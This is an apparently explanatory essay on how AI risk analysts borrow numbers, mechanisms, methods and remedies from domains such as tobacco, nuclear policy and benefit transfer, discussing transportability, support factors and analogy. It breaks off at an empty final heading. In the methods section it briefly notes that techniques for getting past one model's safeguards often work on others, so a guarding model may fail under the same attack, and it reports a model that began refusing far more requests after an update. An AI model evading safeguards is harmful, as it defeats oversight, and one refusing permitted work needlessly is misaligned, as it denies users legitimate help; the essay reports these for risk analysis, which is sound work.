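# When evidence from one kind of harm misleads AI risk assessment

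## What do AI risk analysts borrow from other domains, and why?

AI risk analysts estimate how likely AI systems are to cause particular harms and how serious those harms would be. Direct data on many of these harms are scarce, so analysts often use evidence from other domains. In September 2024, for example, California's governor asked three scholars for advice on governing the most capable AI models. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025 and based part of its advice on the history of tobacco. Tobacco companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while telling the public that the question was still open. Drawing on that history, the report recommended that AI developers disclose more of what they know about their models' risks, and that outsiders be able to check it.

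A transfer is an argument that uses evidence from a source domain (disease from smoking) to support a conclusion about a target domain (harm from advanced AI). A harm domain is a class of harm with its own victims, causes and measures, such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism or damage to users' mental health. Official categories are often broader. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places cyberattacks and biological weapons together under "malicious use", but analysts count breached systems for one and infected people for the other, and a finding about one may be weak evidence about the other.

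Analysts sometimes borrow a quantity from a source domain, either a rate or an effect estimate (a measurement of how much a cause changes an outcome). When they use it in the target domain, it becomes a borrowed estimate.

### Numbers, mechanisms, methods and remedies

Analysts borrow four different things, and each depends on different assumptions.

Numbers are the hardest thing to borrow soundly from another domain. An analyst who uses surgical error rates in a model of bioterrorism, because nobody has measured the step in question, assumes that the people, the task and the meaning of "error" are similar enough in both domains for the rate to hold. An analyst who borrows an effect size also assumes that the cause acts about as strongly in the target domain as in the source. If any of these assumptions is false, the analyst needs to know how far off the figure is, and in which direction,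 to correct it.

A mechanism is an account of how a cause produces a harm. A popular example, which analysts carry from social media to chatbots, is that companies earning money from attention design products to hold it, and that such design harms some users. For this mechanism to apply, the target domain must have a company that profits from time spent, a design that increases it, and users whom the extra time hurts. The sizes of these parts can differ between domains, so a mechanism can carry over when a number does not. For example, a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and nobody would use that figure to estimate anything about AI. But tobacco companies kept quiet because they profited from the product and knew more about its dangers than their customers did. That reason isn't specific to tobacco and could apply to a software firm. An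 analyst can use a mechanism to decide where to look for harm, and perhaps to predict its direction, but not to estimate how much harm to expect.

AI risk analysts also borrow methods, such as probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power and aerospace. Engineers divide a system into parts, take the failure rate of each part from records or models, and combine the rates according to how the parts connect. If a plant has two independent pumps, needs only one, and each fails one time in a hundred, both fail together one time in ten thousand. The calculation needs a history of failures, parts that engineers can study separately, and behaviour that stays the same between the assessment and the accident. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that general-purpose AI makes all three requirements hard to meet. It has little failure history,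 a neural network does not divide into components with known failure rates, and developers keep changing their models. The independence assumed for the pumps is also doubtful for AI models. Bommasani and colleagues note that a technique for getting past one language model's safeguards often works on others, so a second model that guards the first may fail under the same attack.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to give coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and to write down the assumptions behind each estimate. This seems sensible, although the bands depend heavily on the assessors' judgement where a nuclear engineer would have failure records.

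Finally, analysts borrow remedies, such as age limits, warning labels and non-proliferation treaties. They can do this without estimating how large the new harm is. But the remedy must have worked in the source domain, the new harm must have the feature the remedy acts on, and somebody must be able to enforce the remedy.

### Remedies from nuclear, tobacco and oil policy

Nuclear governance appears to be the dominant model in proposals about catastrophic AI risk, according to Hatz (2025). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Many of them discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states keep nuclear material to peaceful uses. Most of the 43 works also stress that copying nuclear governance directly would suit AI badly. Inspectors can track uranium far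 more easily than software. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled the early nuclear programmes. Governments also have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Some of the doubts are about nuclear governance itself, since the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

The nuclear analogy holds up better when it is limited to controlling physical inputs. Non-proliferation policy restricts fissile material because nobody can build a bomb without it, and several scholars propose restricting advanced computer chips for the same reason. This approach requires a scarce physical input, and chips are tangible and have a concentrated supply chain. But hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden fissile material because they are not radioactive. Developers can also release a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves,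 which lets other people use the model without repeating the training. Nuclear weapons have no parallel to this.

Hatz accepts that differences like these limit direct transfer, but argues that the analogy has uses that do not require close similarity. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, provide warnings about approaches that fail, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The concepts and the ambition seem safe enough to borrow, but the warnings are more doubtful because some of them depend on direct transfer themselves. In one work in the review, the philosopher Toby Ord argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under comparable security, and that developers should therefore not leave safety work until the last moment. That rate comes from a single historical episode, which Hatz reports as an "n=1 problem".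 She also reports Ord's caution that history offers no direct view of what would have happened otherwise.

The California group, Bommasani and colleagues, used oil companies as an example alongside tobacco companies. By the late 1960s the American Petroleum Institute had commissioned research linking carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. Both organizations publicly played down the findings. The group concludes that independent assessors should examine companies' claims about risk, and that policymakers should treat simulations as evidence before harm occurs.

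They do not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil firms, or that AI will follow the same course. Computing crosses borders, so a single state cannot regulate it as fully as it can tobacco, and people cannot opt out of AI's effects on society the way they can decline to smoke. Some commenters on the draft went further, objecting that AI companies are more cooperative than the firms in the case studies because they already publish safety reports and invite outside testing.

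The objection has some force against the proposed mechanism, but less against disclosure rules as a remedy. The case for disclosure doesn't require companies to have bad motives, only to know important things that outsiders do not. Researchers can check that directly in AI, and what they have found supports disclosure with little need for the comparison to cigarettes. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release.

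### Why direct evidence is scarce

Some AI harms are too new for anyone to have counted properly. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Gradual harms are even harder to observe. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the evidence on how AI affects individuals and societies as a set of snapshots, such as engagement metrics and case studies, that leave the cumulative course of these effects unknown. There is no past frequency to measure for pandemics started with AI's help.

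Experiments can fill part of the gap, but slowly. The most trusted design is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work. The sessions ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, found that flagship releases from seven leading AI developers came 14 days apart on average in 2025, down from 38 days in 2023. At the 2025 pace, about a dozen new flagship models would have appeared between the last session and the paper.

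Models can also change while a trial is running. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials. One described a publicly available model that began to refuse far more requests after an update. Researchers can't simply repeat a trial on the next model either, because they would have to recruit new participants.

It is also becoming harder to compare work done with AI to work done without it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that many software developers no longer wanted to join a trial in which they would do half their tasks without AI. Of the developers it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the work on which AI helped most.

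Other outcomes cannot be tested at all. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. Existing evidence may also go unpublished. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them, for proprietary or security reasons.

In announcing its panel's findings, the United Nations (2026) warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. Bengio and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that governments acting too early may entrench measures that do not work. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) take another lesson from tobacco and fossil fuels, that calls for stronger evidence served to delay regulation. They want the first AI rules to produce evidence. However, the danger turned out to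 be real in both industries, so these two cases cannot show how often an early alarm is mistaken.

### The statistics of a borrowed number

METR's first trial, in early 2025, shows why random assignment is useful. Experienced developers listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, and METR could attribute the difference to AI because hard tasks were no more likely to be in one group than the other.

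Another sample of tasks would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. At the usual 95% level, about 95 of every 100 intervals that researchers construct this way would contain the true value. METR's interval ran from tasks taking 2% longer with AI to 39% longer, so the data suggested a slowdown but left its size very uncertain. In a later study, tasks done by ten of the same developers took 18% *less* time with AI. The interval ran from 38% less to 9% more, which includes zero, so the result is compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers held back some tasks.

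The baseline is how often an outcome occurs without the cause in question. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 55.3% of participants who had only the internet succeeded at growing cells, against 68.8% of those who also had language models. The difference is 13.5 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.25, though chance remained a possible explanation. Both measures describe the result correctly, but they give different predictions when applied to a domain with a different baseline. If the baseline is 4%, multiplying by 1.25 gives 5%, while adding 13.5 points gives 17.5%. If the baseline is 90%, multiplying by 1.25 gives an impossible 112.5%. An analyst who borrows an effect has to decide whether to hold the ratio or the difference constant, and the source study alone is not enough to decide that.

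Uplift is the increase in what people can accomplish with AI over what they can accomplish with other available tools. The same model can therefore provide different uplift when its users are compared with internet users than when they are compared with people who have an expert at hand. Uplift can also be very hard to measure precisely. In one trial, 4 of the 77 participants with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of the 76 without. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no uplift on this measure, but its data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate. An analyst who borrowed the 0.79 without the interval would be claiming far more than the trial found.

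External validity is the extent to which a study's finding holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. METR's later study included ten returning developers and 47 new recruits. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new recruits, whose interval ran from 15% less to 9% more. The two groups' intervals overlap, so the difference may be noise, but it appeared even though everyone was an open-source programmer in the same study over the same months. An analyst who applies a figure to another harm domain usually changes the people, the task and the outcome together.

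## When does a finding in one setting hold in another?

The simplest case is applying a finding from one group to another that does the same task in the same conditions but differs in age, skill or some other respect. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) shows how to correct an estimate for such a difference and when the correction is valid.

They also suggest why researchers rarely spell out what a transfer assumes, and instead "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Researchers look careful when they warn that a result may not hold elsewhere, but stating the conditions under which it would hold invites criticism of each condition.

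### Reweighting the subgroups

In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. An analyst wants to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If age affects how people respond, the Los Angeles average will be wrong for New York. The analyst can instead keep the result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. This is the transport formula:

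P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P′(z), summed over every subgroup z

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the subgroup. P is the probability in the source population and P′ the probability in the target. The term do(x) means that someone sets the treatment, as in an experiment, instead of letting people choose it. The effect is the formula's result with the treatment minus its result without it.

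Suppose a trial finds that AI help raises the success rate at a task by 20 percentage points for beginners and by 5 for experienced people. In a group that is 80% beginners, the average gain is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. In a group that is 20% beginners, it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. An analyst who applied the 17-point average to the second group without reweighting would predict more than twice the true gain.

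The formula requires the target's mix of subgroups, and nobody has that data for would-be attackers. But if the subgroup effects hold, the gain must lie between 5 and 20 points whatever the mix, and that range may be all an analyst can defend.

### When subgroup effects do not carry over

Reweighting assumes that a beginner in the target gains as much from AI as a beginner in the source. This can fail even when AI acts on people in the same way in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers record language proficiency instead of age. Age affects how people respond to the treatment and proficiency does not, but proficient people tend to be older. If New Yorkers become proficient at a younger age than people in Los Angeles, a person from each city with the same score will probably differ in age, and so in their response.

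Job titles could mislead an AI analyst in the same way. Suppose AI adds 20 points for anyone who has never done a task before and 5 points for anyone who has. If 90% of the junior staff in a trial have never done the task, juniors in the trial will gain an average of 18.5 points. If only half of the juniors in the target setting have never done it, their average gain will be 12.5 points.

Reweighting can also introduce an error. If the two cities have the same age distribution and differ only in how early people become proficient, the Los Angeles average is already correct for New York, and adjusting for proficiency would make it wrong. An analyst cannot tell from data on treatment, outcome and proficiency whether this is the case. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that an analyst has to know how the difference between the populations came about, as well as how large it is.

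A different problem arises when the treatment changes which subgroup people fall into. For example, researchers might group participants by how many times they attempted an experiment, but having AI may lead people to make more attempts. The analyst then needs to know how many attempts people in the target setting would make if they had AI. Observing AI users there gives that number only if nothing else influences both who uses AI and how often they try.

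Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marking every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Any variable left unmarked is assumed to have the same mechanism in both. If the analyst has to mark every variable, the experiment in the source population provides no information about the target. If only the treatment is marked, the measured effect still applies to the target. For example, one group may be much keener to use AI than another. That will affect how much harm the group does in total, but not the measured effect of using AI, because the experiment assigned its use at random.

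An AI analyst who followed this method would have to defend leaving each variable unmarked, which is much harder across harm domains. The basic version of the method assumes that both populations share one diagram. That is plausible for Los Angeles and New York, but it is not obvious for growing cells and breaking into a computer network, because people succeed through different steps and "success" is a different event. The analyst would first have to argue, without help from the formula, that the two tasks have a common structure.

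Khosrowi (2019) notes in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that reweighting corrects for differences in how common a factor is, but the factor may also have a different influence in the target, or the causal pathway may not exist there at all. For example, extra lessons might make schooling more effective in one population and less effective in another where classmates look down on the pupils who need them.

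In the AI example, being a beginner adds 15 points to the 5 that everyone gains. Suppose that beginners in the target task cannot recognise bad advice, so being a beginner instead subtracts 5 points and beginners gain nothing. For a group that is 80% beginners, the formula still predicts a gain of 17 points, but the true gain is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. Knowing the exact mix of people would not have prevented this error.

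### Ratios and differences cannot both carry over

As with the cell-growing result in the biology trial, an analyst has to choose between carrying over a ratio and carrying over a difference. An effect that multiplies the success rate by 1.4 raises a baseline of 5% to 7%, a gain of 2 percentage points, but raises a baseline of 50% to 70%, a gain of 20. In general, a ratio r adds b × (r − 1) to a baseline b, so when baselines differ, the ratio and the difference can both stay the same only if r is 1, meaning there is no effect.

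How to carry an effect over from one setting to another should depend on how AI helps. Suppose that AI raised the success rate from 50% to 70% in the source trial, and that the success rate without AI in the target is 5%. If the task is a chain of independent steps, and AI makes one step 1.4 times as likely to succeed without affecting the others, the ratio should hold and the prediction is 7%. If AI turns failure into success for a fifth of all people in both settings, the prediction is 25%. If AI acts as a second chance that saves a fixed share of those who would have failed, that share is 40% in the source (20 of every 50). In the target it would save 38 of every 95, so the prediction is 43%.

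All three predictions fit the source trial perfectly, so repeating it with more people would not help the analyst choose between them. That requires evidence about which steps people fail at and which of those AI makes easier. Using the transport formula avoids the choice, but only under the stronger assumption that, within each subgroup, success rates both with and without AI are the same in the two settings. This rules out different baselines for similar people.

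### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has written with Jeremy Hardie about how to get from "it worked there" to "it will work here" in policy, as the LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2013) describes their project. A trial shows that a policy made a difference somewhere. According to *Making your policy work for you*, an account of a talk by Cartwright, anyone who expects the same result elsewhere assumes that the same causal principle operates in both places and that both have the support factors the policy needs.

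Support factors are the other conditions needed for a cause to produce its effect. Smaller classes improved results in Tennessee, but California's experience showed that the policy also depends on having enough adequate teachers and space. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, recommend finding such factors by "horizontal search", which means thinking about how and why the policy worked in the original place. They also describe a nutrition programme in Bangladesh that failed although it followed a successful one in Tamil Nadu.

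An effect can vanish when a support factor is missing. Suppose AI help adds 20 points for people with a well-equipped workplace and nothing for people without one. If 60% of the source population has such a workplace, the average gain there is 12 points. If 10% of the target population has one, the average gain there is 2 points. This calculation uses the transport formula again, with subgroups defined by whether people have the support factor. But an analyst can use the formula this way only if somebody has noticed that the factor matters, and nobody can learn that from a trial that gives every participant the same equipment.

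An AI analyst's horizontal search would start with what the trial's organisers provided. For example, participants in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues had a laboratory to work in. Someone planning an attack would have to find one, and the measured benefit of AI may depend on having it. A borrowed estimate could also be too low if participants lacked a support factor that real attackers would have, such as freedom from a time limit.

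### The extrapolator's circle

These corrections all require knowledge of the target, which analysts lack when they borrow evidence. In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To justify a transfer, the analyst must show that the target works like the source in the ways that matter. But an analyst who knew enough to show that might be able to work out the effect from the target alone. Khosrowi gives a simple case in which x causes z and z causes y in the source. To confirm that the same mechanism exists in the target, researchers would have to learn that x causes z and z causes y there, and they would then already know that x affects y.

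One response is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason it should not. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that, oddly, this assumption makes transfers easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two settings. The assumption seems especially unwise for new AI harms, where researchers have had little time to discover the differences.

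Steel's reply is comparative process tracing, in which researchers first work out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the source. They then compare the source and target only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. The most useful step to compare is a late one that every effect of the cause has to pass through. If the cause produces the expected change at that step, the earlier steps must have worked well enough, even if nobody has observed them in the target.

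Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and a trial on humans would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The early chemistry was similar in all three, but at a later stage mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the cells of exposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat was the better model for humans, and researchers learned this without tracing the whole process in people.

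The comparison supported a claim about whether aflatoxins cause cancer in humans, and perhaps a rough claim about how strongly. Rats had less of one kind of DNA damage than human cells did, so Trott suggests the effect in rats could be a lower bound for the effect in humans. Trott also notes that comparing human cells in a dish with cells in living rats weakens this reasoning.

Critics question how widely the method works. Khosrowi reports that the philosopher Julian Reiss questions whether the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) object that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete and may not apply outside the controlled laboratory conditions where scientists gained it, and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically.

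Khosrowi's own objection matters most for AI. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so researchers were looking for the cause of something that had happened. Policymakers more often want to predict the effect of something that nobody in the target has tried. Khosrowi's example is a plan to give out mosquito nets. The nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Before anyone in the target has received a net, researchers have no figures on how people there use them, so they can't compare the target with the source. Giving out some nets to find out would mean running the experiment that the transfer was meant to replace.

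Some chatbot users have already come to harm, so researchers can look among users for the intermediate steps of a suspected mechanism. No one has started a pandemic with AI's help, so analysts have no cases in which to trace the later steps of that harm.

For such cases, Khosrowi recommends gathering evidence without carrying out the whole intervention. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, or ask residents what they would do with a free net. People may misjudge or misreport their own behaviour, but their answers can reveal a difference that no existing dataset contains. For AI, researchers could safely test a single step of an attack, or interview people who know what usually stops attackers. Trials of laboratory skills are already partial tests of this kind. Neither source of evidence is likely to show how large the final effect would be, but they can rule out applying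 some findings to a new setting and make it more credible that others will hold there.

Steel also points out that an intervention can change the system the analyst studied, a problem that no comparison made in advance can remove. He cites an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they began renting machines instead of hiring workers. Poor villagers lost wages, and the customs that richer farmers had relied on to secure their labour decayed. Widespread use of AI could similarly change how attackers, defenders and ordinary users behave, so an estimate that was correct at first may not stay correct.

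### What makes an analogy strong

Many arguments about AI risk contain no effect estimate that an analyst could reweight. The lessons from tobacco companies and nuclear treaties, for example, are arguments by analogy. In such an argument, two things are alike in some known respects, one has a further feature, and the conclusion is that the other may have it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for making these inferences.

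Counting the similarities between two settings doesn't show whether a finding in one holds in the other. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it now resembles Antarctica more closely. But cold is bad for life, so this added similarity makes the case for life on Mars today weaker than the case for life on ancient Mars.

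The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a better method in 1966. Partly following the economist John Maynard Keynes, she compared the features of the source and the target and sorted them into three groups. The positive analogy consists of the features the two are known to share, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, and the argument's conclusion comes from this group.

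Tobacco and AI companies both profit from their products and have private knowledge of the risks, and these similarities belong to the positive analogy. Some AI developers publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models, a difference that belongs to the negative analogy. Whether any AI developer is hiding evidence of a serious danger is not yet known, so that question belongs to the neutral analogy for now.

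Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy. The source and target must share observable features, those features must be causally related to the one the analyst wants to infer, and the source and target must not differ in anything essential to the causal explanation. An AI analyst who followed her would therefore ignore any resemblance that plays no part in producing the harm. For example, the analyst would not treat the fact that AI companies and tobacco companies both employ lobbyists as evidence about whether an AI product is dangerous.

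The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these conditions as an advance but considers them too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, only that they occurred together. The similarities still gave him good reason to investigate, and he proposed an experiment. An analyst also can't decide which differences are essential before knowing what conclusion the analogy is meant to support.

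Paul Bartha, another philosopher, builds his account around that last point. In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020), he asks for a clear statement of how the shared features are linked, within the source, to the feature being inferred. The link may be causal, statistical or of some other kind, and stating it shows which features are critical. The argument is good if the target is known to have at least one critical feature and not known to lack any.

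The tobacco analogy might rest on the claim that companies conceal dangers when they profit from a product, know more about it than outsiders do, and face no effective outside check. If so, outside testing of AI models is critical, because effective testing would remove the last condition. An analyst can investigate how much access testers have and whether companies can suppress the testers' findings. The fact that cigarettes are physical objects and AI models are software doesn't affect this argument.

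Passing Bartha's test shows that a conclusion deserves investigation, but it does not establish how probable the conclusion is, let alone supply an effect estimate for a risk model. The test is also easy to pass when little is known about the target, because a critical feature that nobody has checked does not count against the argument. This is reasonable when choosing what to study. But if we used the test to decide what to believe about a new technology, knowing less about the technology would make a conclusion easier to accept, much as it does when we assume that findings carry over by default.

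### Norton's local facts

John Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for general conditions. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton), he argues that each attempt to separate good analogies from bad ones by their form has needed further refinement, and that every version still relies partly on intuition. In his view, a good analogical inference rests on a particular fact about both systems, which he calls the "fact of analogy".

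Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon illustrates the idea. Through his telescope he saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and then merged with the bright area, as happens on earth when sunrise reaches the peaks before the plains. Norton thinks the conclusion is supported by the fact that straight rays of sunlight produce the shadows in both places, not by the resemblance between the earth and the moon. From that fact, Galileo could infer the mountains by geometry and calculate that the highest rose about four miles. He could just as well have compared the moon to a person turning their head beside a lantern, since the tip of the nose lights up before the rest of the face.

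Norton's best example of how to test such a fact comes from engineering. The Reynolds analogy is the idea that a fluid flowing through a pipe loses heat to the walls by the same process as it loses momentum to friction. If so, a standard measure of friction divided by eight should equal a standard measure of heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers would like to infer heat transfer from it. They tested the equation by measuring both quantities, not by listing similarities between heat and momentum, and found that it is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but wrong for liquids and for smooth flow.

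An analogy can also support one conclusion but not another. Physicists in the 1930s compared the atomic nucleus with a drop of liquid. The comparison worked well for predicting when a nucleus becomes unstable enough to split, but poorly for predicting its energy levels. An AI analyst who followed Norton would therefore judge each borrowed conclusion separately and look for measurements that show where it holds. Researchers in some fields outside AI have checked borrowed estimates this way and measured how large the errors were.

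Bartha agrees with Norton that no universal formula exists and that every analogy has to rest on facts. But he objects that investigators often discover the fact that justifies an analogy only at the end of their work. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that glowing hydrogen might behave like a tuning fork, and searched for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of its light. They had no separate evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, which was what they hoped to learn. The idea eventually failed. Bartha thinks it was still worth testing, whereas on Norton's account nothing justified the inference.

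Both seem right about different uses of an analogy. An analyst who is deciding what to investigate can reasonably follow Bartha, because a wrong guess wastes only the effort of investigating. To put a borrowed figure into a risk model, or to rest a costly rule on it, the analyst needs evidence closer to Norton's standard, showing that the same process operates in both domains and, for a figure, at a similar strength. If that evidence is partial, the analyst may still use the figure at a discount, but the analogy does not determine how large the discount should be.

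Norton's approach and Pearl and Bareinboim's are closer than they first appear. Pearl and Bareinboim's rules are general and mathematical, and once an analyst has drawn the diagram, the rules determine whether an effect can carry over and how to calculate it. But they acknowledge that the analyst must already know enough to say where the two populations may differ, which requires the kind of local facts that Norton and Cartwright would have the analyst look for.

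## How large are the errors when borrowed estimates can be checked?

Environmental economists, development economists and toxicologists routinely borrow estimates. In all three fields, researchers have studied some of the targets directly and measured how far off the borrowed estimates were.

### Moving an environmental value to a new site

A clean river has no market price, so economists estimate what people would pay for one, either by asking them or by studying how far they travel to visit. These studies take time and money, so an agency that needs a figure for a new regulation often borrows one from a place already studied (the study site) and applies it to the place the regulation will affect (the policy site). Economists call this benefit transfer.

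Researchers test a transfer by also carrying out an original study at the policy site. The error is the difference between the transferred value and the local one, as a percentage of the local one. If the transferred value is $70 per household and the local study finds $50, the error is 40%.

Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, reviewed 31 studies that had run such tests and together reported 1,071 errors. The median error, ignoring direction, was 39%. The mean was 172% and the largest error was 7,496%, according to slides in which Kaul and colleagues presented the research. Removing 146 outliers lowered the median to 33% and the mean to 42%. The trimmed figures fairly describe an ordinary transfer, but an analyst with no local study for comparison cannot tell whether a particular transfer is ordinary or resembles the 14% that were removed.

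Some of the spread comes from the arithmetic. Transferring a value of $100 to a site where the local value is $10 gives an error of 900%, while transferring $10 to a site where the local value is $100 gives an error of only 90%. The local study can also be wrong. The same slides give a median error of 35% for surveys that ask people what they would pay, so two surveys could disagree considerably even if the sites were identical. If both surveys overstate what people would pay, comparing them will not reveal it.

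For comparison, *The Benefit-Transfer Challenges*, by Boyle, Kuminoff and colleagues, reports that the average error in commercial property appraisals in the United States was 11%. Appraisers also predict a value from similar cases, but they have recent market prices to work from.

An analyst can transfer a formula instead of a single value. The OECD's *Value transfer*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives an invented example in which willingness to pay is 3 + 0.5 × income − 0.3 × age + 2.2 × education. If the study site averages 40 on income, 40 on age and 12 on education, the formula gives 37.4. If the policy site is the same except for an average age of 60, the formula gives 31.4, whereas a simple transfer would keep the value at 37.4. This method is similar to the transport formula's reweighting and has the same weakness, since the coefficients have to hold in both places.

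Kaul and colleagues found that transferring a function was more accurate than transferring a value. In their regression, the difference was about 11 percentage points of error with outliers removed. But functions are not reliably more accurate. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Practical tools for value transfer in Denmark* lists a 1997 test by Kirchhoff and colleagues. For birdwatching, functions had errors of 2% to 35%, compared with 35% to 69% for single values. For white-water rafting, functions did much worse, with errors of 87% to 210%, compared with 36% to 56% for single values. *Benefit transfer in Europe* (2004) compared what people in different countries would pay to avoid episodes of ill health. Simple transfers between countries had an average error of 38%, and adjusting for differences in income, health and demographics did not reduce it.

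*Making benefit transfers work* (2011) offers a way to reconcile these results and tests it with a survey about water quality in five European countries. A simple average works better when sites are alike, because a function then has little to correct for and adds its own estimation errors. A function works better when sites differ more, provided that its variables are chosen using economic theory rather than by how well they fit the original data.

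Whether a 39% error matters depends on the decision. If a regulation costs $1 million and the borrowed estimate of its benefits is $3 million, an estimate 39% too high means the true benefit is about $2.2 million, and the regulation is still worthwhile. If the borrowed estimate is $1.2 million, the same error puts the true benefit below the cost. The OECD suggests that low accuracy may be acceptable for an initial screening of options, but not for settling compensation in court. It also describes an English dispute over water companies' licences to take water from rivers, in which even a perfect value per household would not have prevented the mistake. The number of households assumed to value the River Kennet was too high, and the decision was overturned after a review cut that number by a factor of 75.

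### Predicting one development programme from another

Governments and charities have run the same kinds of anti-poverty programme in many places, so researchers can check how well results in some places predict results in others. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) uses 635 evaluations of 20 types of programme, including deworming, microfinance and bed nets. Of the 635 evaluations, 474 were randomised controlled trials.

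She grouped the results by programme and outcome. One group, for example, covered the effect on school enrolment of conditional cash transfers, which are payments to families who meet conditions such as sending their children to school. For each group she estimated the average effect and how much the true effect varied between studies, after allowing for chance. She then calculated how well someone could predict the effect of a similar programme in another setting.

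In the median group, the prediction had the right sign 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error in size was 2.15 times the average effect. These two figures are consistent. For example, if a programme's true effects follow a bell curve with an average of 2 points and a standard deviation of 4, an analyst who predicts 2 points everywhere will typically be wrong by 4 points, twice the average effect, and the programme will do harm or nothing in about 31% of places.

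The published figures are slightly worse. In *Generalisability*, Collins reports from the 2020 paper that the sign of the effect was right 61% of the time and that a naive prediction of its size was likely to be off by about 249%.

Chance accounted for only 9% of the variation that Vivalt observed, so larger trials would not have helped much. Most of the variation reflected real differences between the programmes, the places or the people. The accuracy of predictions varied greatly by type of programme. Predictions had the right sign at least 90% of the time for bed nets and malaria, for conditional cash transfers and enrolment, and for text-message reminders and attendance. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, they had the right sign only slightly more than half the time.

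Vivalt also tested whether knowing more about each study would improve the predictions. For each group of studies, she chose the one characteristic that best explained the differences in their results. Accounting for it removed about 70% of the variation between studies in deworming's effect on children's weight for height. However, a characteristic chosen afterwards can easily fit by luck when there are only five studies, as there were here. For cash transfers and school attendance, the best characteristic removed only about 6%. In the published paper, she concludes that study characteristics can reduce the variation appreciably, but an analyst would have to know beforehand which characteristic to use.

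### From animals to people, and from one chemical to another

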